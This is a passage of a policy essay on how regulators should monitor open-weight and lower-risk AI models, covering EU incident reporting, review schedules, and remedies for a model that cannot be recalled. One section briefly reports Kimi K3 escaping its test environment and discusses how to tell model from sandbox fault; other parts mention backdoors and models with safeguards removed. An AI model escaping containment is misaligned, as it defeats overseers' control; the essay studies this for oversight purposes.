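Article 73 requires the provider of the high-risk system, not the developer of the model inside it, to report incidents. The Act lists deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits as a high-risk use. The council built its system and uses it under its own name, so it is probably the provider and would have to report its own incident. If it had bought the system from a software company, it would have to tell the company immediately and then the authorities. If it couldn't reach the company, it would take over the duty to report, which is sensible for open-weight products because their makers sometimes disappear.

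Neither the developer of Wren nor the volunteer would have to report anything, even if one of them had caused the fault. Article 73 doesn't apply to them because they supplied no high-risk system. Wren is too small to be covered by the Code or the American laws, and the Code applies to someone who modifies a model only if they retrain a systemic-risk model heavily enough to count as its developer.

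In December 2026 the council has no duty under Article 73 either. The article formally began to apply in August, but the rules that define high-risk systems start later. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, therefore gives 2 December 2027 as the start of incident reporting for uses such as the council's, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys. Until then, the AI Act requires reports of serious incidents only for systemic-risk models, which periodic review already covers.

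Some gaps will remain after 2027. Suppose a small company builds a companionship app on Wren, and the app encourages a depressed user to harm himself. If he dies, the harm is as serious as any in the Act's definition, but Article 73 does not apply because companionship is not on the list of high-risk uses. None of the four sets of rules would require the app's maker, the developer of Wren or anyone else to report the death.

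A better rule for lower-risk models would make the duty to report depend on the harm instead of the category of use. Any organisation that offers or uses an AI system professionally would have to report a death or serious injury that it reasonably connects with the system. Most small companies would never have to file a report, so the burden would be light. Someone who only published the weights should be exempt because they rarely know what happened, but the regulator should be able to ask them questions.

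### Why reports may not lead to the model

An applicant who receives a refusal letter from a council may not know that software was involved. From December 2027 the council will have to tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system for these decisions. Even then, a single applicant can't see a pattern in the decisions, because she doesn't know how the system treated everyone else.

The council may know little about the model. If the page for Wren-Forms doesn't mention Wren, the council can't name the parent model in its report, and the regulator has to try to identify it by comparing the models' weights or answers. A national authority that can't get information about a general-purpose model inside a high-risk system can ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to supply whatever is relevant. But the open-source exemption may have freed Wren's developer from writing the technical documentation,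 so the AI Office might have little to send.

Reports about one model can also arrive under many product names. Suppose a fault in Wren causes 12 incidents across eight products, and no product appears in more than two reports. An official who sorts the reports by product will see nothing unusual unless they know that all eight products contain Wren. The reporting form should therefore ask for the hash of the model file, which an organisation that runs its own copy can calculate in minutes, and the regulator should use the hash to trace the model.

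act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains the European Commission's concern that early signs of an incident are often scattered and easily overwritten. Deployers of high-risk systems will have to keep automatic logs for at least six months, but a slow pattern of discrimination may take longer than that to notice. Article 73 also requires a provider to inform the authorities before altering the system in ways that could affect the investigation. The council can follow this rule more easily than the customer of a hosted model could, because it can save an exact copy of the weights, instructions and settings before repairing the live system.

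People who misuse a model deliberately will not report themselves. The Act's duties for deployers don't apply to someone who uses AI for personal purposes. The victim may see only a fake image or an empty bank account, with no sign of which model was involved.

### How much goes unreported

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that criminal misuse of AI-generated content is well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe it is remain limited. Public collections of incidents don't fill this gap. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor both rely heavily on news coverage, so their totals depend partly on what interests journalists. A famous chatbot's mistake is much more likely to appear in them than a fault in a council's benefit system.

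Medicine has had reporting systems for decades and gives a better idea of how many incidents go unreported. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries and found that a median of 94 per cent of reactions went unreported. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department estimated that hospitals' incident systems captured only 14 per cent of the events that harmed Medicare patients. Staff often had not realised that they should report what had happened.

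AI incidents could be harder to report than these, because a doctor usually knows which drug a patient took. A rough calculation shows how the losses add up. Suppose people recognise the role of AI in half of all incidents, report 14 per cent of those, as in the American hospitals, and can identify the model in half of the reports:

0.5 × 0.14 × 0.5 = 0.035

The regulator would then receive a usable report for 3.5 per cent of incidents. If it waited for three usable reports before opening a review, about 86 incidents would have happened, on average. Only the 14 per cent comes from real data, and that data is about hospitals, but any plausible figures lead to the same advice. The regulator should treat one good report as a sign that other incidents have gone unreported, and it should never treat a lack of reports as evidence that a model is safe.

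Fear of punishment is one cause of under-reporting that a regulator can reduce. According to the firm act legal, the Commission has made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the firm adds that it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice. If the first council to report an incident were fined for it, other councils would probably start describing theirs as ordinary errors.

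### Deciding whether to open a review

A low threshold for reports would overwhelm the regulator if every report led to a full review. An official should first spend a day or two checking whether the harm is serious or likely to recur, whether the model plausibly contributed to it, and whether anyone can reproduce the fault. A report that a chatbot gave a wrong train time would go no further. The council's report would pass this check at once, because the fault is serious and easy to test.

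The check also gives some protection against false reports. A competitor could file many complaints about a rival's model, but it can't make the model fail a test run on the regulator's own copy of the model.

EU law already requires national authorities to evaluate an AI system if they have "sufficient reason" to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, even if no one has reported a serious incident. The AI Office has narrower powers over the general-purpose models on which these systems are built. It can evaluate a model for systemic risks only if the model is in the systemic-risk tier. For a model outside that tier, such as Wren, it can evaluate only whether the developer has met its legal duties, and an exempt open-source developer has few such duties.

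This limit matters less for open weights than it would for a hosted model, because the regulator can test its own copy of Wren.

### One deployment, one derivative or the whole family

The regulator next has to find out how far the fault extends. It can write 200 pairs of benefit applications that differ only in the applicant's name, and run them through the council's system, through Wren-Forms with plain instructions, and through the original Wren. The results point to one of three scopes:

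| Where the fault appears | Likely source | Scope of the review |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the council's system | The council's instructions, data or other software | One deployment |
| In Wren-Forms, but not in Wren | The volunteer's fine-tuning | The derivative, anything built on it, and their deployers |
| In Wren as well | The original training | The whole family |

Suppose the council's system treats the minority applicant worse in 31 of the 200 pairs, Wren-Forms in 28 and Wren in 3. If all three treat the other applicant worse in about 3 pairs, the result for Wren is random variation. The fault almost certainly came from the volunteer's fine-tuning. The regulator should review Wren-Forms and look for other organisations that use it, but it has no reason to involve the developer of Wren or the thousands of people who use other versions.

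If Wren had failed too, the regulator would still need to test a sample of its derivatives, because later training can weaken or strengthen a fault. Some derivatives might be safe, and their users would want to know.

For most faults, a proportionate review starts with the narrowest scope and widens it if test results justify it. A suspected backdoor is an exception because an attacker could exploit it in every version while the regulator is still testing the first. The regulator should therefore warn all known deployers of the model family first and narrow the scope later.

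### Image models altered to produce child abuse material

Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. None of the four sets of rules requires anyone to report this as an AI incident. Image generation is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and these models would normally fall far below the compute thresholds of the Code and the American laws. The people who make the images are committing a crime, and the children in them may never learn that the images exist.

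Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned these systems if someone puts them on the market or into service for this purpose, or if they lack adequate safeguards and can foreseeably produce such material without significant technical modification. The ban most obviously targets people who publish models altered for abuse, but an anonymous volunteer who gives such a model away may fall outside the part on "placing on the market", because the Act connects that term with commercial activity. The developer of the original model may also fall outside the ban if abusers had to change the model significantly first.

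A developer that learns of misuse may have to take corrective measures. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) says these should be reasonable given how the developer released the system, for example as open source. This is realistic, since the developer can't correct other people's copies, but it also means that the ban requires less of developers where the material is hardest to stop.

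Regulators have found it easier to investigate hosted tools. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes formal investigations by the Commission and by British and Irish regulators into AI-generated sexualised images, such as those from Grok, the AI tool on the social network X. They could start with a company that ran the tool and had records of its use. For altered open weights, the best sources of information are the police and child-protection hotlines, which already collect reports of the images. If they told the AI regulator whenever the same altered model appeared in several cases, the regulator could open a review of that model without waiting for a report that no one is obliged to send.

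### Kimi K3 leaves its test environment

According to MacCarthy, the security researchers who found that Kimi K3 had escaped from its test environment reported no intrusion into anyone else's systems. The escape caused no death, damage or disrupted service, so it was not a serious incident under Article 73. It would not have met California's definition either, which counts loss of control only if it causes death or injury. If Moonshot followed the EU Code, the escape could count as a near miss and bring forward the next update of the model's safety report. If the model had been in a lower tier, no rule would have required any action.

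An incident like this should open a review even if it harms no one, because the next user might run the model on a less isolated computer. The regulator should first find out whether the model or the test environment was at fault. It could run several comparable models in the same environment, then run Kimi K3 in a more secure one. If every model gets out of the first environment but Kimi K3 doesn't get out of the second, the main problem is a badly built test environment. If only Kimi K3 gets out of the first, its deployers need to know.

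### Attackers who use open-weight models

Bengio and colleagues cite security analyses by AI companies indicating that malicious actors, including state-linked groups, use AI tools in cyberattacks. Some of these tools run on open-weight models. For example, the hacking tool used in the attack on South Korean banks in autumn 2026 reportedly ran on a model from DeepSeek, which publishes its weights.

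Data protection or cybersecurity law often requires victims of such attacks to report a breach. In the EU, for example, a company that loses personal data normally has 72 hours to tell the data protection authority. Its report describes the stolen data and the affected customers, but rarely identifies the attacker's model, because the company sees only what happens on its own network.

The Code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, which BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* also lists, seems to fit these attacks better. But the five days start only when a developer learns that its model was involved, and the developer of a downloaded model might never learn this, or might learn it from the news. For this reason the Code also requires developers to monitor media reports, research papers and incident databases, and to give users and outsiders a way to report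 incidents, as the Future of Life Institute notes.

A general rise in attacks should not trigger a review of any particular model. The regulator wouldn't know which model to review, and better security advice to potential victims would do more good. In the South Korean case, at least the developer is named, and a regulator could start by asking the investigators which version the attacker used. The case for a review becomes much stronger if investigators find the same model on several attackers' machines. The regulator could then test whether that model helps attackers more than the alternatives do. If it doesn't, restricting it would achieve little because attackers would switch to another one.

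### Researchers' reports of flaws

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes incident reporting partly as an early warning system that lets authorities find harmful patterns. Reporting would give earlier warnings if some triggers did not require harm.

The most useful trigger for a review is a flaw report, in which a researcher shows that a model can fail in a dangerous way before it has hurt anyone. The researcher should identify the exact version by its hash and explain how to reproduce the failure. Because the regulator can download the same weights, it can often confirm the flaw within a day. One confirmed report should be enough to open a review.

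Europe has no obvious place to report a flaw in a lower-risk model. Anyone can complain to a national authority, and companies that build on a general-purpose model can complain to the AI Office, but both kinds of complaint must allege a breach of the AI Act. A researcher who finds a dangerous flaw in a lawfully published, exempt model can't allege one. She could try to interest the Act's scientific panel, which can alert the AI Office to a concrete risk at EU level, but a flaw that affects 40 small clinics might not be big enough. A simple public address for flaw reports would close this gap at almost no cost.

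The regulator also has to decide when to publish the flaw. Software companies usually get time to prepare a fix first, and most customers then install it. With open weights, many copies will never receive a fix, so a detailed announcement can help attackers for years. But if the regulator says nothing, deployers can't protect themselves. It makes sense to warn known deployers and the main inference providers first, then publish a description that tells users which versions to avoid without explaining how to exploit them.

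### Clusters of complaints and sudden growth

Minor complaints can reveal a serious fault if enough of them arrive together. Suppose products built on Wren normally draw four complaints a month, and one month they draw 11. If complaints arrive independently at a steady rate, chance alone would produce 11 or more in about 0.28 per cent of months. That would be rare for any one model family, but a regulator watching 1,000 similar families would get about three false alarms a month at this threshold. Raising the threshold to 13 complaints would reduce that to three or four a year.

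More complaints may just mean more users, so the regulator should compare the number of complaints with the best available estimate of use. A television report can also prompt 50 complaints about an old problem in one evening. An official should therefore read the complaints before opening a review, and treat 11 about the same error as more worrying than 20 about unrelated ones.

A sudden rise in use can justify a check even if nobody has complained. The regulator may have put a model in the lowest tier partly because few people depended on it. That reason no longer holds if the number of organisations using it for high-risk purposes rises from 5 to 60 in three months, or if an inference provider makes it the default model for half a million customers. Downloads are a weaker signal, because a new automated test can triple them overnight.

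The response to growth should be light, because growth is not evidence of a fault. The regulator could run a standard set of tests on the version people actually use and ask the largest deployers whether they have seen problems. Testing Wren-Forms with paired applications when the tenth council adopted it would have taken a few hours and revealed the discrimination without anyone having to notice a pattern in the refusals.

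## Choosing between periodic and incident-triggered review

A regulator can't schedule even a few hours of testing for each of thousands of lower-risk models, so it has to decide which to review periodically and which to review only after a reported incident.

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) describes a similar choice in how the US Congress supervises government agencies. Congress can use "police patrols" that search for misconduct, or rely on "fire alarms", meaning complaints from citizens and interest groups. The paper argues that fire alarms are more efficient. For AI models, the better choice depends on how often a fault causes harm and how likely someone is to report it.

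### How long each rule takes to find a fault

Suppose a dangerous fault appears at a random time, for instance because new software gives a model an ability it lacked. The regulator reviews the model every *T* years, and each review has the same probability *d* of finding an existing fault, whatever happened in earlier reviews. On average, the first review comes *T*/2 years after the fault appears. It takes 1/*d* reviews on average to find the fault, and each one after the first adds another *T* years:

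mean delay with periodic review = T/2 + T(1/d − 1) = T(1/d − 1/2)

Now suppose the regulator waits for incidents instead. The fault causes harmful incidents at an average rate of *r* a year, and each has an independent probability *p* that someone reports it and correctly names the model. The first such report opens a review, which finds the fault because investigators know what to look for:

mean delay with incident-triggered review = 1/(rp)

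mean number of incidents, including the one that opens the review = 1/p

The table applies these formulas to two hypothetical models, assuming annual reviews that find a fault half the time (*T* = 1 and *d* = 0.5). One model helps online shops answer customers and sometimes wrongly refuses a refund. The other could help someone shut down a power grid.

| | Refund model | Power-grid model |
|---|---|---|
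| Harmful incidents a year (*r*) | 20 | 0.05, or one in 20 years |
| Probability of a usable report (*p*) | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Delay with annual review | 1.5 years | 1.5 years |
| Expected incidents by then | 30 | 0.075 |
| Delay with incident-triggered review | 0.5 years | About 22 years |
| Expected incidents by then | 10 | 1.1 |

Waiting for incidents works better for the refund model, because the regulator finds the fault a year sooner and 20 fewer customers lose out. It is useless for the power-grid model. People are unlikely to use any model for 22 years, so the regulator would probably either never review it or review it only after the disaster. With annual reviews, the chance of a disaster before the regulator finds the fault is about 7 per cent.

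When disasters are rare, a long period without one is weak evidence of safety. Even if the power-grid model had the fault from the start, there would be a 61 per cent chance of no incident in ten years.

A review opens after about 1/*p* incidents, however often they happen. A regulator that chooses the incident rule for a model therefore accepts about that many incidents of whatever kind the model causes, which is tolerable if they are ten wrongly refused refunds but not if even one is an attack on a power grid.

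With these annual reviews, the incident rule is faster if usable reports arrive more often than once every 18 months. The refund model well exceeds that rate when *p* is 0.1. But the rough calculation based on American hospitals put *p* at 0.035 for AI incidents. At that level, the incident rule would take 1.4 years and 29 incidents, which is hardly better than annual review. Waiting for three reports also removes the advantage, since the delay would be 1.5 years even with *p* at 0.1.

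Near misses make the incident rule more useful for rare disasters. If the power-grid model's fault also caused two near misses a year, and 30 per cent of them led to a usable report, the regulator would open a review after about 1.7 years on average, usually before anyone was harmed.

For periodic review, a better test can shorten the mean delay as much as a shorter interval can. Raising *d* from 0.5 to 0.8 cuts it from 18 months to nine, the same as reviewing the model twice as often.

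The least realistic assumption is that each review is as likely to find a fault as the last, even if earlier reviews missed it. A test that misses a fault this year may miss it every year. If reviewers always find half of all faults and never find the other half, *d* is still 0.5 on average, but the faults they can't find will last until someone reports them. High-risk models therefore need incident reporting as well as scheduled reviews. The incident formula has a similar weakness, because a company that doesn't know which model its product contains will leave the model's name out of every report.

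### What a fixed staff can cover

If the EU evaluation unit's 36 staff again spent half their time on reviews, they would have 792 person-weeks a year, enough for 33 full reviews of 24 person-weeks each.

Suppose reviewers were responsible for 1,000 lower-risk models. Reviewing each one annually would take 24,000 person-weeks, about 30 times the staff time they have. If they did nothing else, they would review each model every 30 years, and a fault would last about 45 years on average before they found it, because reviews miss some faults. Brief checks of two person-weeks each would shorten the cycle to two and a half years. But if a brief check found only 20 per cent of faults, a fault would still last more than 11 years on average.

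The incident rule takes much less staff time. If people sent in 200 reports a year and each took two days to check, checking them would take 80 person-weeks. If 15 of those reports led to narrow reviews of six person-weeks each, the total would be 170 person-weeks, about a fifth of the staff's time.

Even a regulator with enough money for annual reviews would gain little from them at this level of risk. Adding an annual review to the incident rule would shorten the mean delay for the refund model from 6 months to about 4.6 and avoid about 2.3 incidents. If 50 of the 1,000 models developed a similar fault each year, annual reviews would avoid about 116 incidents. Each incident avoided would take roughly 200 person-weeks of review, or about four years of an official's time, which is too much work to prevent one wrongly refused refund.

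### Medical devices

EU law already varies the timing of safety reports for medical devices by risk, dividing the devices into four classes. Class I has the lowest risk and includes ordinary wheelchairs, while class III has the highest and includes pacemakers. *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) requires manufacturers in classes IIb and III to update a safety report at least once a year. In class IIa they must do so when necessary and at least every two years. For class I, Article 85 requires a simpler report, which manufacturers update "when necessary".

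The manufacturer writes these reports, so the schedule is a much smaller burden on the authorities than the reviews in the calculation above. For class III and implantable devices, an independent certifier called a notified body must also review each report.

The EU may soon relax this schedule. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025) describes a December 2025 proposal under which manufacturers of class IIb and III devices would update the report after the first year and then every two years, or after a significant change. Manufacturers of class IIa devices would update it only when necessary. For some kinds of device, notified bodies would examine technical documents only when concerns arise instead of in every surveillance cycle, according to Arthur Cox's *MDR IVDR overview of the Commission's December 2025 proposed amendments*. The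 European Parliament was due to vote on the changes in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

MedTech Europe (2026), which represents device manufacturers, argues that less routine paperwork would free people to notice safety problems earlier and examine high-risk products more closely. That is possible, but detection would have to improve a lot to make up for less frequent reports. If a yearly report has a 50 per cent chance of revealing a fault, the mean delay in finding it is 18 months. Moving to a two-year interval doubles that delay to three years. To keep it at 18 months, each report would need an 80 per cent chance of revealing the fault.

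The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) estimates that the whole package would save more than €3 billion a year. The Commission considered an impact assessment unnecessary and didn't carry one out. The device rules therefore show that lawmakers find this pattern workable, but they are weak evidence that it catches faults in time.

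### What happened when England stopped inspecting its best schools

English schools provide evidence about outcomes. In 2012 the government exempted primary and secondary schools rated "outstanding", the top grade, from routine inspection. Ofsted, the schools inspectorate, could still visit one if exam results, staffing data or complaints caused concern, or if the school changed significantly. Until the exemption ended in 2020, these schools were under something close to incident-triggered review.

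Ofsted's *A return to inspection* (2022) reports that about 1,900 schools lost the top grade during the exemption, usually after a risk assessment triggered an inspection. But another 1,400 kept the grade throughout because no one inspected them.

When routine inspections resumed, Ofsted started with the schools it had not visited for longest. In 2021/22 it gave new grades to 371 of them, on average more than 13 years after their last inspection. Only 17 per cent were still outstanding, 62 per cent were good, and 21 per cent were below good. Ofsted had assessed the risk at these schools many times without finding enough cause for concern to justify a visit.

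The triggers also seem to have been poor at identifying which schools had declined. During the exemption, 71 per cent of inspections ended with the school losing its top grade. Among the schools that Ofsted graded in 2021/22, which had not raised enough concern to prompt a visit, 83 per cent lost it. If the risk assessments had worked well, these schools should have done much better than those Ofsted had chosen to visit.

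This comparison is imperfect because Ofsted made the top grade harder to get in 2019 and the pandemic disrupted schools before the later inspections. The share of schools that kept the grade also rose as Ofsted worked through the list, to 21 per cent in 2022/23 (Schools Week, *Schools keeping top Ofsted grade almost doubled last year*) and 40 per cent a year later (Whittaker, *More 'outstanding' schools keep top Ofsted grade, but why?*). This may be because Ofsted first inspected the schools that had gone longest without inspection, or because inspectors became more reluctant to downgrade schools after a coroner ruled that an inspection had contributed to a headteacher's death.

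Ofsted's *State-funded schools inspections and outcomes as at 31 August 2020* gives a more striking but less useful comparison. In 2019/20, 84 per cent of the outstanding schools under routine inspection kept their grade, compared with 15 per cent of the exempt schools that Ofsted inspected. Ofsted had picked many of the exempt schools because of concerns, and the routinely inspected schools were of different kinds, such as nurseries and special schools.

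Serious failures were rare even among the schools that had gone longest without a visit. In 2021/22, 4 per cent of them received the lowest grade, and 3 per cent had ineffective arrangements for protecting children. The exemption mostly allowed gradual decline, which is tolerable in a low-risk tier if someone eventually checks for it.

### Where these comparisons fail

A medical device has a known manufacturer, which usually knows how many it has sold. EU law requires safety reports for devices in classes IIa and above to include the sales volume and an estimate of who uses the device. The developer of an open-weight model can supply neither. A school inspector can visit the whole school, but a model may be in use in thousands of places that the regulator can't find.

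A manufacturer can also recall a faulty device, but with open weights, finding a fault helps only the people whom the regulator can reach and persuade to act. If the refund model's fault causes 20 incidents a year, finding it a year earlier could prevent all 20 on a hosted service, but only 12 if the model is open-weight and the regulator can reach 60 per cent of its use. Each review therefore achieves less after an open release, which is another reason to spend more on testing beforehand.

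Aircraft and AI models also differ in who modifies them. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) explain in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that a company that wants to modify a certified aircraft needs a supplemental certificate to show that the altered aircraft is safe. They doubt that similar rules would be practical for everyone who modifies AI models, because there are so many of these people and many have few resources.

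Williams and colleagues suggest that governments first regulate the original developers and issue voluntary guidance for modifiers. If modified models still cause enough harm, the case for regulating modifiers directly would be stronger. This approach makes legislation depend on incidents, so it has the same weakness as incident-triggered review of models. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable cases of harm from modified models, and suggest this may be because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm. If so, a government could wait a long time for evidence while the harm continued.

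A traceability rule like the one in EU food law would partly solve this problem. EU food businesses must be able to say who supplied a product and whom they supplied it to, so an inspector can trace a contaminated ingredient in both directions. Someone who publishes a modified model can't list everyone who downloaded it, but they can name its parent model. That would raise *p*, and doubling *p* halves both the delay and the number of incidents before a review.

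### Arguments for relying on one rule

One argument for putting every model on a schedule is that the incident rule uses the public as testers. The people a faulty model harms may be the least able to complain, as with the housing-benefit applicants. A regulator can also measure *d* by giving its reviewers models with planted faults and counting how many they find. It has no comparable way to measure *p*, so its estimate could be ten times too high without anyone noticing. Amanda Spielman, then Ofsted's chief inspector, said of the school results that "removing a school from scrutiny does not make it better", according to The Independent's *Ofsted downgrades more than 80% of outstanding schools inspected last year*. She had a stake in inspection, but the results support her.

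The argument for periodic review is convincing for any model that could cause a disaster. For other models, frequent reviews would cost too much, and a schedule that reviewed each model only once every 30 years would have little practical effect.

Supporters of a pure incident rule could reply that incidents reveal dangers reviewers did not think to test for. A scheduled review of the original Wren would have found nothing, because a volunteer's fine-tuning caused the fault. Incident reports also direct officials to models that are harming people, and most small developers would never hear from the regulator.

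Critics of periodic review could also cite medical devices as a warning against requiring more checks than reviewers can carry out. When the current EU rules took effect, a shortage of notified bodies, the organisations that assess devices, caused bottlenecks, and lawmakers repeatedly extended the deadlines for existing devices. The Commission's evaluation linked problems with the rules to reduced availability of some innovative and niche products. A small laboratory that had to wait a year for a routine review might stop publishing models.

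These are good reasons not to schedule regular reviews for most models. But reviewing the power-grid model only after an incident would mean waiting for an attack, and no saving in staff time would justify that.

### Combining the rules

Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, combines periodic and incident-triggered review. Authorities inspect high-risk systems periodically, or sooner if they see signs of a violation. They monitor medium-risk systems through reports, random sampling or independent assessments. They inspect low-risk systems after incidents or complaints, or when safety requires it, "without creating unnecessary obligations" (official translation in VGP, *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

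It is too early to judge the results, because high-risk systems already in use have until March 2027 to comply, or until September 2027 in education, healthcare and banking, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The law classifies AI systems rather than the models inside them, so it may not cover weights that are published but not built into a system.

A regulator with 792 person-weeks a year could run a similar combination for 10 high-risk and 1,000 lower-risk models:

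| Task | Amount in a year | Person-weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Full reviews of high-risk models | 10 models, twice each | 480 |
| First checks of reports about lower-risk models | 200 reports, two days each | 80 |
| Narrow reviews after incidents | 15 | 90 |
| Brief checks of randomly chosen lower-risk models | 50 | 100 |
| Renewals of low-risk classifications | 333, two hours each | 17 |
| Reserve for urgent work | About one full review | 25 |

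Random sampling would find few of the faulty models. If 5 per cent of the 1,000 models had a serious fault, and a brief check found it half the time, 50 checks a year would find one or two faulty models. Each model would be checked once every 20 years on average.

The sample is useful mainly for estimating how many faulty models the incident reports miss. Suppose the checks find a serious fault in 3 of the 50 models. That suggests about 60 faulty models in the whole tier, although with so small a sample the number could be from about 12 to 165. If incident reports had led the regulator to only four faulty models that year, they would have missed most of them even on the low estimate. The regulator could then make reporting easier, or move some kinds of model to scheduled review. Ofsted had no such sample of its exempt schools, which may be why the 2021/22 results came as a shock.

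The regulator should choose the sample at random from its own list, not from models that developers volunteer. It could also check a few widely used models, but should leave them out of the estimate because they aren't typical.

Moving models between tiers lets the regulator correct mistaken classifications. Promotion to the high-risk tier should be quick. One confirmed test result that shows a dangerous ability should be enough, even if nobody has been harmed. Demotion should require a full review, because a dangerous model in the lower tier may go unexamined until it causes a disaster, whereas a model that doesn't belong in the high-risk tier wastes 48 person-weeks a year.

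The regulator also needs a gap between the thresholds for promoting and demoting a model. If it promoted models that scored above 50 per cent on a test and demoted those that scored below 50, a model near that level could change tiers at every review by chance. Promoting at 50 and demoting at 40 would prevent most of these changes.

In Vietnam, a deployer inherits the provider's classification and must work with the provider to change it if a modification creates new or higher risks. This is awkward for open-weight models because the publisher may be an anonymous volunteer. A deployer or outside researcher should be able to request a move to a higher risk class without the provider, if they supply a result that the regulator can reproduce.

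Promotions also take staff time. The reserve in the table would cover one new high-risk model for about six months. After that, the regulator would have to demote another model, reduce its sampling or get more staff. If it can do none of these, it should still promote the model and announce that the review is overdue. Leaving the model in the lower tier to fit the budget would lead deployers to think it is safer than the regulator believes.

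An expiry date prevents a low-risk classification from lasting only because nobody has reviewed it, as happened with the top grades of 1,400 English schools. RAPS's *Euro Roundup* reports that UK medical device manufacturers must similarly update their post-market surveillance reports at least every three years, whereas the EU's class I rule sets no maximum interval.

If low-risk classifications also expired after three years, about 333 of the 1,000 would come up for renewal each year. The regulator could run an automatic test on its own copy of each model, then have an official spend two hours comparing the result with the last one and checking who now uses the model. Most old models would pass easily, because newer ones can do more. A model that had gone from hobby use to hospital use, or whose test score had risen sharply with new software, would get a more thorough check.

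Developers should not have to apply for renewal, since many volunteers would never respond to a renewal notice. If missing a notice made a model high-risk, the top tier would soon fill with abandoned low-risk models, such as translation tools.

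## Acting on a dangerous model that cannot be recalled

Suppose Heron, the hypothetical open-weight model with strong hacking skills, had solved 64 per cent of the hacking challenges at its second full review in month 11, above the regulator's limit of 60 per cent. It has 4,000 known derivatives, inference providers in several countries serve it, and nobody knows how many private copies exist. The developer agrees to take down its own page, which stops some new downloads but does not affect people who already have the weights.

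The regulator can't recall Heron, but it can make the model harder to get and run, and its victims harder to hurt. The remedies differ mainly in who has to act:

| Remedy | Who has to act | Main legal basis | Who escapes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from platforms | Hosting platforms | Platforms' own rules; EU law on illegal content | Anyone who has a copy |
| Refusal of service | Inference and cloud providers | Contracts; possibly US export rules | People with their own hardware |
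| Notices | Known deployers | Product safety and cybersecurity law | Deployers nobody has found |
| Procurement bans | Public bodies | The government's control of its own purchases and systems | Private users |
| Export controls | Companies under one country's law | In the US, the Export Administration Regulations | Foreign developers; holders of published weights |
| Liability | Companies that sell or run the model | Product liability and other civil law | Anonymous or bankrupt defendants |
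| Criminal law | People who commit crimes with the model | Laws on hacking, fraud and abuse images | Offenders the police can't identify |
| Public defences | Possible victims and their suppliers | Cybersecurity law, though many measures need none | Victims who don't adopt them |

### How fast removed models come back

Removing a model from hosting platforms takes little effort, and platforms have a reason to cooperate. The EU's Digital Services Act gives them a "safe harbour" from liability for illegal material that users upload, provided they act quickly once they know about it. The European Commission can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model. In the United States, platforms mostly act under their own rules.

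The best evidence on what removal achieves concerns image models. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) studied 23,947 of them on eight platforms, all advertised for purposes that at least one major platform prohibits or restricts. About three-quarters were for sexual or nude images and 38 per cent were for copying protected characters. Many are therefore far less dangerous than Heron.

On 23 April 2025 Civitai, which hosted more of these models than any other platform in the study, tightened its content rules. The next day, users copied a large number of the models to an archive that publishes no content policy. Of the models in the study that reached the archive in April, 79 per cent arrived that day. New uploads of these models to Civitai hardly changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May.

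Wang and colleagues also found 997 models that Civitai had removed but the archive still offered. These made up 12 per cent of the archive's models in the study, which is not the share of removed models that survive. Calculating that share would require a count of the removed models that nobody archived. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) has the same limitation. It examined sexual image models that users of the forum 4chan had shared through one archive, and found that the original platform had deleted 63 per cent of them at least once. Removal clearly fails often for models that people badly want, but nobody seems to know how often it succeeds.

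Removal can also be slow. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) describes how users archived more than 5,000 deepfake models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, where some stayed for nearly five months despite repeated takedown requests. In November 2026 Hugging Face removed one model marketed for cyberattacks. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported that in July the platform held more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed, and that many were still there.

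Copies make uncensored text models hard to remove. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 3,471 original uncensored models on Hugging Face and 8,164 compressed copies. If the platform deletes an original, the copies remain on other accounts. But three accounts had published 52 per cent of the copies, so the platform could remove thousands of files by acting against a few large accounts. One of the three, with 936 copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face. It would be useful to know how many of those copies are back under other names.

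The image archive has a similar weak point, because it stores few files itself and mostly links to other sites. Wang and colleagues traced many of the files to 942 Hugging Face repositories uploaded by only 424 accounts. Hugging Face's moderators could easily miss these repositories, because most had no description or an empty one and the site depends heavily on users to report problems.

Wang and colleagues want platforms to share the hashes of models they have removed, so that others can block the same files. This would work well against exact copies, but the regulator would need to list every known version of Heron, including compressed ones, and keep adding new ones. It should also send the list to the platforms before it announces its decision, because the announcement could prompt people to save copies. The rush to do so in April 2025 came a day after a public change of rules.

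Blocking uploads is probably more effective than deleting models later. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) reports that Civitai said it had stopped 400 attempts to upload models optimised for making child sexual abuse material, and that it removed about five to ten models a month. It is too late to block the original Heron model, but platforms could still block new derivatives.

### Inference providers, deployers and buyers

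Some forbidden models are available from companies that a regulator could contact. Wang and colleagues found that two inference providers offered 3,930 of the image models, nearly all of them at one company. Such a provider has a list of its customers and can switch a model off for all of them at once.

The effect of cloud companies refusing to run a model depends on its size. Most people who want to misuse a model as large as Kimi K3 would have to rent machines. If Heron runs on a laptop, a refusal by every provider would delay a criminal by only a few hours. And cloud companies can only refuse customers they know are running Heron.

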